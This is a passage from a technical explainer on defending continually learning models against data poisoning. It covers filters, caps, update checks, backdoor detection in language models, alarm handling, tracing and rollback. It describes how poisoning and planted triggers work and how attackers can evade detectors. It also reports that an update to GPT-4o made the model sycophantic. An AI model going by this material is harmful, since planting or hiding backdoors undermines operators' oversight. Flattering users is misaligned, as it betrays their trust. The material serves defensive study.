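This is the ratio of poisoned records to honest ones. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by only about $0.05r$, no matter how long the attack lasts. To move it by $2r$, they would need to control two thirds of the data.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on real requests to a web server. They used 20 kinds of hostile request, each between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the filter's boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for the filter to accept them. For one predicted to need 15.2%, a simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

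The result assumes that the distribution of honest data doesn't change. If users' behavior is already shifting in the direction the attacker wants, the attacker needs less poisoned data. The formula also assumes that the filter keeps accepting honest records, but it may start to reject some of them as the mean moves away from them.

The operator can reduce $\nu$ by capping how much each account contributes. Suppose 34,000 honest accounts send one record each, and a spammer's 300 accounts send 20 each. The spammer's 6,000 poisoned records could eventually move the mean by $0.18r$. A cap of one record per account cuts this to less than $0.01r$. If the spammer responds by opening more accounts, the operator has to apply the cap to groups of linked accounts instead.

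A cap is less effective against an attack that needs a fixed number of examples. The spammer's 300 accounts could still supply 250 poisoned records without any account going over the limit.

Caps also limit honest users who have a lot to contribute. A hospital that treats most of a country's patients with a rare disease might send nearly all the useful scans from one account. A charity might submit text on behalf of hundreds of people who speak a minority language. The operator could raise the cap for accounts it has verified, but attackers would then gain more by stealing those accounts.

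### Pausing or delaying learning

When an attacker moves the mean, some honest records end up outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest watching the false positive rate. If it rises above a limit, the system stops learning and returns to an earlier, safe version. In their experiments, the filter normally rejected 0.1% of honest requests, and 0.5% was a reasonable limit.

This rule would also stop a model from learning when honest users suddenly change their habits, which is when it most needs to learn. An attacker who only wants to keep the model out of date could trigger the rule on purpose. The operator needs a supply of records known to be honest, since otherwise an increase in rejections could mean the filter is correctly blocking an attack.

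Measuring the false positive rate reliably takes time, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the filter learns from it. A delay also gives the operator time to receive complaints, ban accounts and discard the data those accounts supplied.

Delaying training on new data does more harm when the model needs to learn quickly. A spam filter that waits a day will let a new type of spam through for a day longer. If Composer, which has a five-hour update cycle, waited a day, each update would train on conversations with a version about five releases old. A delay also doesn't stop an attacker whose accounts still look honest when the delay ends.

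### Testing data against trusted examples

An operator can also reject data that makes the model worse, which researchers call "reject on negative impact". The operator trains one copy of the model with a suspicious group of records and another without it, then compares their accuracy on trusted examples. If the copy trained without the group scored 98.7% and the other scored 97.1%, the operator would discard the group.

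Testing the model on a trusted set is a good way to catch poison that lowers overall accuracy, such as junk mail filled with everyday words. Checking labels doesn't reveal that attack, but a poisoned spam filter would start to block ordinary messages in the trusted set.

Targeted poisoning usually passes the test, because the trusted set is unlikely to contain the few messages it affects. Small groups of records are also hard to judge, because one poisoned record may have no measurable effect without hundreds of others. Testing larger groups partly solves this, but the operator then discards more legitimate data with each rejection. Testing 40 groups separately could also require 40 extra training runs for every update.

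Trusted examples can also be out of date. In the earlier example of a newsletter that customers tire of, the trusted set might still label it as wanted mail. Learning from the honest reports would then lower the model's score on that set, and the test would reject them. This test makes a genuine change look more harmful the more it contradicts the old labels.

### Comparing independent groups of users

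Ordinary changes often appear among many unrelated users, while an attacker can change only the data from accounts they control. An operator can therefore check whether a change appears in several groups that an attacker would find hard to join all at once, such as new free accounts, customers who have paid for years, and users in different countries. Dividing accounts at random wouldn't work, because it would spread the attacker's accounts evenly among the groups.

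Suppose the filter starts to receive many requests to move one kind of advertisement out of the junk folder. Users with accounts less than a month old move 35% of the copies, but users with accounts more than a year old move only 2%. If the change came from a new delivery company's notices, both groups would probably be moving them. A gap this large is a good reason to keep the new accounts' feedback out of the next update until someone has looked at it.

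The comparison gives some evidence about where a change came from, which a single drift alarm does not. The evidence isn't proof, since students who all open accounts in September may like different advertisements from older customers, and a patient attacker can open accounts a year in advance or buy old ones. If the attacker's records match honest ones in every group, no test of their content can tell them apart.

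Requiring several groups to agree before the model learns something can also keep it from learning facts that only one group has evidence for. For example, a slang term may be common in one city and unknown elsewhere, or a drug's side effect may appear only in patients with one rare condition. The operator can send a few such cases to someone who knows the subject.

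## Checking each model update for poisoning

Some poisoned records will get past any data screening, so an operator also needs to check what the model has learned before releasing an update. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one. It suggests comparing each update's metrics with those of the original model or the last version, and asking a person to verify the update if a metric diverges by more than a set amount. The operator can also run the old and new versions in parallel, either in a sandbox or by giving the new one to a small group of users. How often a person tests updates depends on the application and how much risk the operator will accept. With Composer's five-hour cycle, manually checking every release would mean about five checks a day.

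A parallel run reveals more if the operator compares individual answers instead of averages. Suppose the old and new versions of the spam filter sort the same 100,000 messages and each gets 98.7% right. Their answers differ on 500 messages, where the new version corrects 250 of the old one's mistakes and makes 250 new ones. If 120 of the new mistakes are copies of one advertisement, someone may have taught the filter to let it through.

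This comparison works only if the attacker's target appears during the run. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until after the release to use the trigger.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI attributes the problem to its own training changes, not to an attack. But the change came partly from user feedback, and the update passed the kinds of checks that the NCSC recommends.

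According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The new version generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

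The test with users and the training both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in the test. Poisoning through ratings could get past such a test for the same reason, especially if the test group includes some of the attacker's accounts. The operator should therefore choose testers whose ratings the model didn't train on.

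OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests, and that it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the user tests looked good. These are sensible changes, but a test for sycophancy won't detect a model that writes insecure code. Operators would also benefit from a check that doesn't require them to guess what might have changed.

### Measuring how far an update moves the model

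One such check looks at the model's weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from a series of batches and lose access to each batch after training on it. To keep the model from forgetting old lessons, the operator penalises large changes to its weights, a technique called regularisation. Update $t$ chooses the new weights $w_t$ by the rule

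$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \Big[ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}) \Big]$$

The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average error on the records in the new batch. The second is the penalty for moving away from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how large that penalty is in each direction. A larger penalty protects what the model has already learned but slows new learning, and an infinite penalty has the same effect as rejecting the batch.

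Hu and Duan describe an attack by its frequency, its size and whether it shifts the data.

- Frequency. A frequent attack poisons a fixed share of all updates. An infrequent one poisons a fixed number, however long the model keeps learning.
- Size. Each attack has a budget for how much it can alter a batch. The attack is unbounded if this budget grows at least in proportion to the total number of updates, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
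- Shift. A shifted attack moves the average of the data in some direction. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero, though the attacker can choose the noise to do as much damage as possible.

A large change in the weights is a warning sign, but the operator can't tell from it which batch is poisoned. The change may come from a poisoned batch corrupting a sound model or a clean batch correcting a poisoned one. Suppose the model is a single number, the right answer is 10, and the penalty makes each update move the model halfway to the value in the new data. A poisoned batch with a value of 18 moves a correct model by 4, from 10 to 14. If earlier attacks have moved the model to 18, a clean batch with a value of 10 also moves it by 4, from 18 to 14.

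Hu and Duan's solution, which they call task-to-task verification, uses the last two changes together. If $u_t$ is the change in the weights at update $t$, the detection score is

$$d_t = \lVert P_t u_t - Q_t u_{t-1} \rVert$$

The matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ come from the penalties and from the curvature of the error, meaning how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values. They cancel out the influence of everything before the last two batches. In the single-number example, the score reduces to

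$$d_t = \lvert 2u_t - u_{t-1} \rvert$$

which is exactly the gap between the values in the two latest batches. The table follows the example through one attack, ignoring noise and assuming that the operator doesn't respond.

| Update | Value in the data | Model afterwards | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | None yet |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (poisoned) | 18 | 14 | +4 | 8 |
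| 4 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 |

The model is still changing at update 5 as it recovers from the attack, but the score has already returned to zero. The score is the same at updates 3 and 4, although the poison is in the newer batch at update 3 and the older batch at update 4. The system can't tell these cases apart, so it discards both updates when the score jumps and restores the version before them. This usually loses one clean update for each poisoned one.

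Hu and Duan tested the method by splitting CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each into 100 batches of 500 images and poisoning ten of the batches. The system raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. It detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the undefended model's accuracy stayed so stable that an operator watching only accuracy would have seen little sign of an attack. Accuracy was less stable for the CIFAR-10 model, which had no earlier training.

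The attacks in these tests were crude, though. On CIFAR-100, a frozen network represented each picture as 768 numbers, and the attacker added 10 to each number. An outlier filter might have caught that before training. The batches were also random samples of one dataset, so the tests don't show how often harmless changes in the data would cause a false alarm.

Pawlak and colleagues tested a different detector on a subtler kind of poison, the distorted but correctly labelled pictures described earlier. They ran each batch through the model before and after training on it, and measured how quickly the difference in the network's internal activity grew from layer to layer. They set the detection threshold using one early batch, which they assumed was clean. The detector caught 80% of attacks that distorted every category in a batch. Attacks that distorted half the categories had done more lasting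 damage, and it caught 60% of those.

Its overall accuracy was 92.3% on the first kind of attack and 86.2% on the second. Since 92% of the batches were clean, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The figures imply that the actual detector wrongly flagged about 7% of clean batches in the first test and 12% in the second.

### Attacks that regularisation cannot withstand

Hu and Duan also proved that in some learning problems, no choice of penalties can guarantee that the model's error will shrink to zero if the attacks are frequent and either shifted or unbounded. This is true even when the honest data never changes.

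Their proof uses a model with a single weight. Let $m_t$ be the model's average error after update $t$, and let $c_t$ be the share of the old weight that survives the update, which depends on the penalty. If an attacker shifts every batch by $\Delta$, then

$$m_t = c_t m_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\Delta$$

and after $T$ updates

$$m_T = \Delta + \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)(m_0 - \Delta)$$

The product is the share of the starting weight that survives all the updates. If it shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$, so the model has learned the attacker's answer. If it doesn't, part of the starting error remains even when nobody attacks. A model that learns enough from new data to correct its starting error will therefore also learn the attacker's answer when that data is poisoned.

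In the earlier example, every batch would have a value of 18. Neighbouring batches would agree, so the task-to-task score would stay at zero. No other calculation on the same batches could reveal the poisoning, because they would look exactly like honest data if the right answer were 18. The operator would need trusted data from another source.

Averaging over $T$ batches reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of $T$ at most. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to $T$, the two effects cancel and the error never disappears.

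The table gives the results for each kind of attack.

| How often | Size | Shifts the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of updates | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer |
| A fixed share of updates | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer |
| A fixed number of updates | Unbounded | Yes or no | The model converges with task-to-task verification |
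| A fixed share of updates | Bounded | No | The model converges, and faster with penalties designed for the attack |

The theorem is a little weaker than the table suggests. Hu and Duan count an attack on any fixed share of updates as frequent, but the attacker in their proof poisons every update. The proof therefore doesn't show that an attacker who poisons 5% of updates would always succeed. A method that compares many batches might still let the clean batches outvote the poisoned ones.

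The case in the last row of the table calls for a different defence, because rejecting every poisoned batch might leave the operator nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan adjust the penalties to make the model less sensitive to noise in the directions where it would do the most damage. In their CIFAR-100 test, this limited the loss of accuracy even when every batch was poisoned.

The same experiments show that mixing old examples into each update, as advised earlier, is not always the best defence. A method that did this performed better than plain regularisation when ten batches in 100 were poisoned, because its stored examples were mostly clean. But it did much worse than the regularised methods when every batch contained noise designed to disrupt it.

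### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

Under the guarantee for task-to-task verification, if an attacker poisons $K$ updates out of $T$, the attack's contribution to the final error is roughly proportional to $K^2/T$. With ten poisoned updates, this ratio is 1 after 100 updates and 0.1 after 1,000. If a spammer keeps poisoning 1% of updates, the ratio is $T/10{,}000$, which grows with time. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who eventually stops, but operators of a popular service can't count on that.

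It also assumes linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and that one fixed set of weights is always correct. The kinds of input can vary between batches, but the right answer for a given input never changes, so the theory leaves out the hardest kind of drift. In the single-number example, a legitimate and permanent change from 10 to 18 would produce the same score of 8 as the attack.

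The theory also covers only overall error, which a backdoor barely changes. A few hundred poisoned records among tens of thousands might not move the weights far enough to distinguish the update from an ordinary one, and Hu and Duan didn't test this.

Storage is the other obstacle. For a model with $p$ weights, the full method stores $3p^2 + 2p$ numbers. The final layer that Hu and Duan trained on CIFAR-100 has about 77,000 weights, so it requires about 18 billion numbers. A language model with 8 billion weights would require about $2 \times 10^{20}$ numbers, or hundreds of exabytes.

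A simpler approximation keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which treats the weights as if they didn't interact. This reduces the total to about $5p$ numbers, or 80 GB for the same language model at two bytes each. The reported experiments used this approximation, so it can work, at least on small models and obvious attacks. The operator would still have to estimate the curvature for every update. Cursor trains Composer by reinforcement learning, which may not fit the update rule. Hu and Duan leave large neural networks to future work.

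### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example in which a small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore any wrong answer the user suggests. A set of poisoned training examples, which begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", teaches it to agree with the user instead. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the prompt includes the trigger phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

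Models like this one answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the backdoor, so a test set of ordinary questions wouldn't reveal it. The trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible phrases of that length. Adding more ordinary questions to the test set would hardly improve the odds that one of them contains the trigger.

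Software can search for triggers more cleverly than by guessing, but the results are mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but has no clean version of the model and no training data. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the behaviour never found the planted trigger, but instead found general-purpose jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

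Hughes and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they provoked the bad behaviour. This search found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, so the result shows that an operator can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. The search also takes about 3.6 million queries per model.

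The operator of a model that keeps learning has an advantage here, because the log contains the data that went into the update. If the trigger is a fixed phrase that appears in the poisoned records, the operator can look for it among phrases that are unusually common in the latest batch. This wouldn't always work. In some of Hughes and colleagues' models, the trigger was a name that never appeared in the training data, which contained only related expressions.

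### Looking for backdoors inside the model

Several methods published in 2026 look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity or weights. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a scanner for models with publicly available weights. TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes two of the signals the scanner uses. A trigger in the prompt draws the model's attention and makes its output less random, and backdoored models can leak material they memorised.

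*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false positives among 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be well above zero. The scanner was less reliable on six models trained to write insecure code, where it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

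An operator can also check an update by comparing the new version with the old one. Khilar scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights affected it. The raw scores were almost useless, because two unrelated clean updates of the same model gave very similar rankings. Comparing each token's score with its scores in several clean updates solved this. With that correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, including "ledger" in the example above.

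In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise an update's weight changes on one page. A large language model then read the page and a short brief on what the update was meant to change. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief described the new address as intentional, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47.

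A false positive rate of 2.2% is low for a single review but causes problems when updates are frequent. If a model were updated every five hours, there would be a false alarm about every nine or ten days. If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor, only about 4% of the flagged updates would contain one.

The brief is also harder to write for a model that learns from its users. A company that pays for a change of web address knows what it asked for, but the operator of the spam filter can say only that the update should reflect whatever users reported last night. An update trained on a spammer's false reports would also fit that brief.

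Bulut also had both versions process six example tasks and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. The reviewing model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors from this list, so reading the weights wasn't clearly better than running the model. Running the model worked much better for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. The reviewer caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the outputs and none from the weights.

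Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing outputs can reveal a backdoor because the backdoor often makes its own words slightly more likely in ordinary text, even without the trigger. Training can remove this trace, and the output comparison then fails. The best weight-based method still ranked a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but other changes to the training can hide a backdoor from weight-based methods. No single method worked in every case, so an operator has good reason to use both kinds.

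Even a word at the top of such a list isn't proof of a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Comparison with these models showed that two apparent detections reflected only what the model had trained on. On a live service, a new delivery company's name could top the list just because it appeared in the training data.

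An investigator may not need the exact trigger to confirm a suspected backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to rank groups of prompts by how suspicious they are. In all eight backdoored models tested, the prompts that matched the trigger ranked well above a random baseline. For a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter also produced an unusually strong signal, so prompts on related subjects could lead an investigator to the trigger.

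It is uncertain whether any of this works on the largest models. Bulut's main results come from a model with 270 million weights, and Khilar's 14 successes come from two models of similar size. Khilar also cites a classifier for detecting poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much worse on large, complex ones.

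An attacker who knows the detector can try to evade it. In Khilar's tests, an attacker who controlled the training process could hide the trigger from the detector without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that someone who builds certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A user who poisons a live model has less power, because they supply data and the operator runs the training, but they may still be able to choose examples that make the backdoor less conspicuous.

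There is little evidence about backdoors that build up over many updates. In 2025, Pawlak and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet evaluated model inspection methods in continual learning. The 2026 tests by Bulut, Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues each compared a finetuned model with the model it started from, which resembles a single update. If an attacker adds 25 poisoned examples a night, each update may contain only a small part of the backdoor's trace. The operator could compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier, but the difference would also include everything the model had legitimately learned since.

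## Handling an alarm: false positives, tracing and rollback

Attacks are rare on most services, so most alarms are false even when the detector is good. Suppose a service receives 1 million queries a day, 1,000 of them from an attack. Its detector catches 90% of the attack queries and wrongly flags 1.9% of the harmless ones, the rate Ko and colleagues measured when they tested PrivMon on shifted copies of CIFAR-10 pictures. The detector raises 900 true alarms and about 19,000 false ones, for a precision of about 4.5%. At a minute per alarm, checking them all would take 41 people a full working day.

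The odds show where the problem lies. If $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the odds that a flagged query belongs to an attack are

$$\frac{\text{attack queries}}{\text{harmless queries}}\times\frac{D}{F} = \frac{1{,}000}{999{,}000}\times\frac{0.90}{0.019} \approx \frac{1}{21}$$

Only 1 query in 1,000 is an attack, so although a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 47, only about 4.5% of flagged queries are attacks. Catching every attack query would raise this precision only to 5.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.7%.

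In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined how false alarms limit software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example was a small network that produces 1 million log records a day, with two break-ins that affect ten records each. Even if the software caught all 20 records, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that staff would quickly learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

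The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It can also be the same for a useful detector and a useless one. Suppose one detector scores half of the attack queries above every harmless query, but can't distinguish the other half from harmless traffic. Another scores half of the harmless queries below every attack query, but can't distinguish the other half from attacks. Both have an AUC of 0.75. The first can catch 500 of the day's 1,000 attack queries with no false positives. The second has a precision of at most 0.2% at any threshold.

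### Scoring accounts instead of queries

An operator can reduce false alarms by combining the evidence from many queries. Suppose the day's harmless queries come from 49,950 accounts that send 20 each, and the attack comes from ten accounts that send 100 each. The operator investigates any account with at least five flagged queries. If false positives fall at random, a harmless account has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of reaching five, so only one or two will. The attacker's accounts will have about 90 flags each. The operator would therefore investigate 11 or 12 accounts, ten of which belong to the attacker.

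Hostile accounts are rarer than hostile queries in this example (one in 5,000 versus one in 1,000), so the improvement comes entirely from having more evidence about each account.

Real false positives tend to cluster, which makes the result much worse. If the 19,000 false flags all came from 190 security cameras that sent 100 similar frames each, the operator would investigate 200 accounts to find ten hostile ones. That is still far less work than checking 20,000 queries, and an analyst could probably recognise a camera quickly. An attacker could also stay below five flags per account by sending one query from each of 1,000 accounts. The operator would then have to link the accounts before scoring them.

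The operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Suppose one account in 1,000 is hostile and the detector has the same two rates as before. If it flags an account's first query, the account has a 4.5% chance of being hostile. The chance rises to 69% if it also flags the second query, and to 99% if it flags the third. These figures again assume that false positives are independent, so they wouldn't apply to a camera. Waiting for three flags does little harm against an attack that needs thousands of queries, but an attacker who needs only one query will get the answer before the operator acts.

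### Harmless users who resemble attackers

Some legitimate software sends exactly the kind of traffic that stateful detectors look for.

| Source | Attack it resembles | Possible way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Automated retries | Repeating one query to average out noise in the scores | Each repeat follows an error or a timeout |
| Software tests | Sending altered copies of a record, or repeating a question after each update | The same list of inputs runs every time |
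| Video streams | Sending altered copies of a picture | Frames arrive at a steady rate, whatever the model answers |
| Privacy auditors | Membership inference, which is what they are running | Advance notice from the auditor |

Retries are the easiest to handle. If the service stores each answer and returns it whenever a client repeats a query exactly, legitimate software still gets its answer, and an attacker can't average out the noise by sending the same query again. The service should discard the stored answers when it updates the model, or users will keep getting old ones.

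Software tests are harder to distinguish from attacks because developers deliberately include difficult cases. A company that uses an image classifier might rotate a picture slightly to check that the label stays the same, and rerun the check after every update. An attacker could send the same queries for a different reason. A stable list of inputs and a long-standing customer account are evidence of testing, though an attacker could steal such an account.

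An auditor's queries may be identical to an attacker's, so the operator needs to agree with the auditor beforehand on the accounts and dates. The operator should still log the queries and run the detector on them. It can then measure the detection rate on a set of known attack queries, which live traffic usually lacks.

### Choosing a response

The less certain an alarm is, the less harm the response should do to an innocent user. An attacker can also learn more about the detector from some responses than from others.

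| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | Loss of privacy if staff read the queries | Nothing |
| Slow the account | Delays, which may break automated services | Roughly where the limit is |
| Ask for proof of identity | Time and privacy, and some users can't comply | That the account is under suspicion |
| Refuse the query | No answer, perhaps when it matters | Which queries the detector flags |
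| Return a random answer | A wrong answer that looks real | Little, unless the answer is obviously wrong |
| Leave the data out of training | Nothing immediate, but the model may learn less about such users | Nothing until after an update |

Watching suits weak alarms. The NCSC recommends keeping flagged behaviour for audit and reviewing it regularly, which lets an analyst return to a weak alarm when a second one arrives.

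Limiting an account's query rate mainly affects attacks that need many queries. The HopSkipJump attack on one CIFAR-10 picture takes about 4,200 queries, so it would last six weeks at 100 queries a day. An attack that sends only five shifted copies of a picture wouldn't be affected.

PrivMon can reject a flagged query, warn the user or return a random prediction. If it returned random predictions, then at the false positive rate in the opening example, about 19,000 harmless queries a day would get an answer that might be wrong. This could be tolerable in a photo-sorting app but would be dangerous in a service that reads X-rays. Refusing to answer is much safer there because the doctor knows there is no result.

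Excluding suspicious records from training is usually the best response to suspected poisoning. The user still gets an answer, and the model never learns from the record. The operator can therefore set a low alarm threshold and accept many false positives, as long as they don't all come from one group of users. Exclusion does nothing against membership inference, because the attacker learns from the answer. An operator who uses one threshold for both attacks will probably set it too high for poisoning or too low for membership inference.

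### Tracing poisoned records

If poison gets through and the model misbehaves, an investigator needs to find the records responsible. Suppose a user reports that the spam filter let through an advertisement for a fake pharmacy. The investigator can send the same message to older versions of the filter to find the update that changed the answer. They can search 128 stored versions in seven tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. They can then use the lineage record to identify the data that went into that update.

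This works well for a sudden change. In a slow campaign, the filter's confidence may fall a little with each update before its answer changes, so the first version to misbehave may come weeks after the first poisoned one. The investigator should therefore compare scores as well as labels, and examine several of the updates that came before the change.

An update may still contain tens of thousands of records. Influence functions are a standard way to estimate how much each one contributed to an answer. For a model trained on $n$ records, removing record $z$ changes the model's error on the attacker's chosen answer by approximately

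$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_a^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_z$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the error on the attacker's input and on the training record, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total error. A large positive value means training on the record helped push the model toward the attacker's answer.

Influence functions work much better for simple linear models than for neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used them to trace a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and both precision and detection rate were below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Part of the difficulty is that poisoned records work as a group.

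Shan and colleagues therefore designed a method that searches for groups. It starts with the input the model got wrong, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data.

1. For each training record, it estimates how the weights in the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that record.
2. It divides the records into two clusters with similar estimated effects.
3. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster while retaining the rest.
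4. It checks the wrong answer again. If the copy is at least as confident in that answer as before, the forgotten cluster was probably innocent, and the method removes it from the list of suspects.
5. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can't divide or remove any more.

They tested this on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. Five of the results show the range of tasks.

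| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Detection rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch as a trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Patch as a trigger | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 minutes |
| Glasses as a trigger | Face photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Altered pictures with correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Backdoor in a malware classifier | Malware features | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

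The slowest of the nine took about three and a half hours. In the test with glasses, the poisoned records that the method missed had contributed little to the attack. Removing them from training reduced the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned records chosen at random.

The method can also help decide whether poisoning caused a wrong answer. An ordinary mistake usually depends on many parts of the training data, so forgetting either cluster changes it. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset, and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool an unpoisoned model. It correctly attributed none of them to poisoning.

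These results are better than an operator of a live model should expect. The tests with triggers used training data that was 10% poisoned by default, while 250 poisoned items would be only 0.6% of one night's feedback in the earlier spam filter example. Each model had also trained on one fixed dataset instead of a long series of updates. Shan and colleagues tested several ways an attacker could disguise the poison. Disguising it lowered precision to 94% in one of the harder cases but also made the attack much less successful.

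They warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone causes a wrong answer that leads the method to blame an innocent supplier of data. They advise having a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action, and note that records of the data's origin must be accurate and hard to alter. Even an accurate trace will lead to the victims if a spammer uses stolen accounts.

### What has followed since 2022

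Later research has extended tracing to other systems. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) starts from a malicious code suggestion that a user has reported and looks for the fine-tuning examples that caused it. It assumes that the provider doesn't know the attacker's strategy or how many examples were poisoned. It also assumes that the provider hasn't stored the gradients (the adjustments computed from each example during training), because they take up too much space.

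*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers models trained by many participants, each using their own data. The participants send the operator only their updates to the shared model, so the operator never sees the training data. The paper's method, FLForensics, is used after a poisoned model has been deployed, and looks for the malicious participants rather than individual records.

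For systems that look up documents or memories, *TracLLM* (2025) searches the text given to a language model for the passages that led to a wrong answer. If one of them is a false memory, the investigator can delete it. They should also check any memories the system saved while relying on it, since a false refund policy, for example, might have been copied into notes from other conversations.

An outside auditor has a harder job than the operator. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an auditor who must work out which of the model's tasks was poisoned without having the poisoned examples or an input that activates the attack. The paper notes that methods for finding suspicious training examples require access to the training data. An operator who deletes that data can't use these methods either.

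### Returning to a clean version

Once the investigator knows when the poison entered, the simplest repair is to restore the last version of the model from before then, though that version lacks everything the model has learned since. The NCSC advises operators to keep datasets under version control so that they can return to a known good state.

Suppose the spam filter updates every night on about 41,900 pieces of feedback, and the first poisoned update was 30 nights ago. The investigator traces the attack to a group of accounts that supplied 3,000 false labels over those 30 nights. The other 1,254,000 pieces of feedback appear honest.

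| Repair | Honest feedback lost | What the operator must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old version and stop there | All 1,254,000 items | The old version |
| Return to it and replay the later data without the suspect items | None, if the investigator identified the items correctly | The old version, all 30 batches and their lineage |
| Unlearn the suspect items from the current version | None directly, though accuracy may fall | The current version and the suspect items, plus clean data for many methods |

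If the operator only returns to the old version, the filter will let through any spam that became common in the past month. The operator may still want to roll back immediately to stop the attack, and then replay the later data before releasing a repaired version.

Replay also takes time, during which new updates fall due. If there are $n$ updates to replay, each replay takes $r$ hours and a new update arrives every $u$ hours, catching up takes

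$$T = \frac{nr}{1-r/u}$$

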